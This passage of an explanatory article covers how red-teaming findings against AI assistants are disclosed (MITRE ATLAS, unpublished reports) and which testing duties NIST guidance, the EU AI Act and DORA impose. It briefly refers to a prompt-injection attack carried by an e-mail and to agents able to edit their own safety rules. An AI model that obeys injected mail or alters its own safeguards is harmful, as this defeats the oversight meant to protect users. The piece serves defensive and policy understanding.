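ATLAS is the better route for reporting the technique as well as the flaw. The company can submit the attack as a case study, which MITRE would label as an exercise. Any part of the attack that ATLAS doesn't already cover might also justify proposing a new entry, especially if it recurs in other products. MITRE runs a separate AI incident-sharing scheme where participants exchange anonymised reports of real attacks and accidents. The holiday e-mail would belong there only if the search of old logs showed that somebody had used it in a real attack.

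Many findings are never published. A consultant's contract usually gives the client control over publication, and the client may fear lawsuits, lost customers or attacks before the flaw is fixed. Lawyers sometimes commission the test themselves, hoping to keep the report out of later court proceedings. Independent researchers also take a risk by publishing, because a product's terms may forbid the testing that exposed the flaw.

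The consumer assistant on Mondaq shows the usual compromise. The client received a full account of the attack, while the public got the method without the product's name or confirmation of a fix. Users of that assistant can't tell that they are affected, but owners of similar products can at least check whether their agents can edit their own safety rules. A company that can't publish a whole finding should try to publish the condition that made the attack possible.

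### What NIST and EU law require

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the American agency NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document the security of their AI systems. In a July 2024 companion profile for generative AI, it suggests red teaming to test resistance to prompt injection, poisoned data and attempts to copy a model. Dreadnode's system labels its results with the framework's item on security, MEASURE 2.7. That label shows which part of the guidance a test relates to, but not that the test was sufficient.

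Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires only the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing. They must conduct and document the tests to find and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The duty falls on the developer of the model inside the e-mail assistant, not on the company that uses the assistant, so the tests would not cover the company's mail server.

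Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including through poisoned data and misleading inputs. It doesn't specifically require red teaming. These duties don't apply yet, and an ordinary e-mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, sets a stricter rule for banks and other financial firms. Firms that regulators select must undergo tests that imitate real attackers on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Such a test could include an e-mail assistant if it supports a critical function. The vendor may replace the model behind the assistant several times between tests, so the firm would still need its own regression tests.
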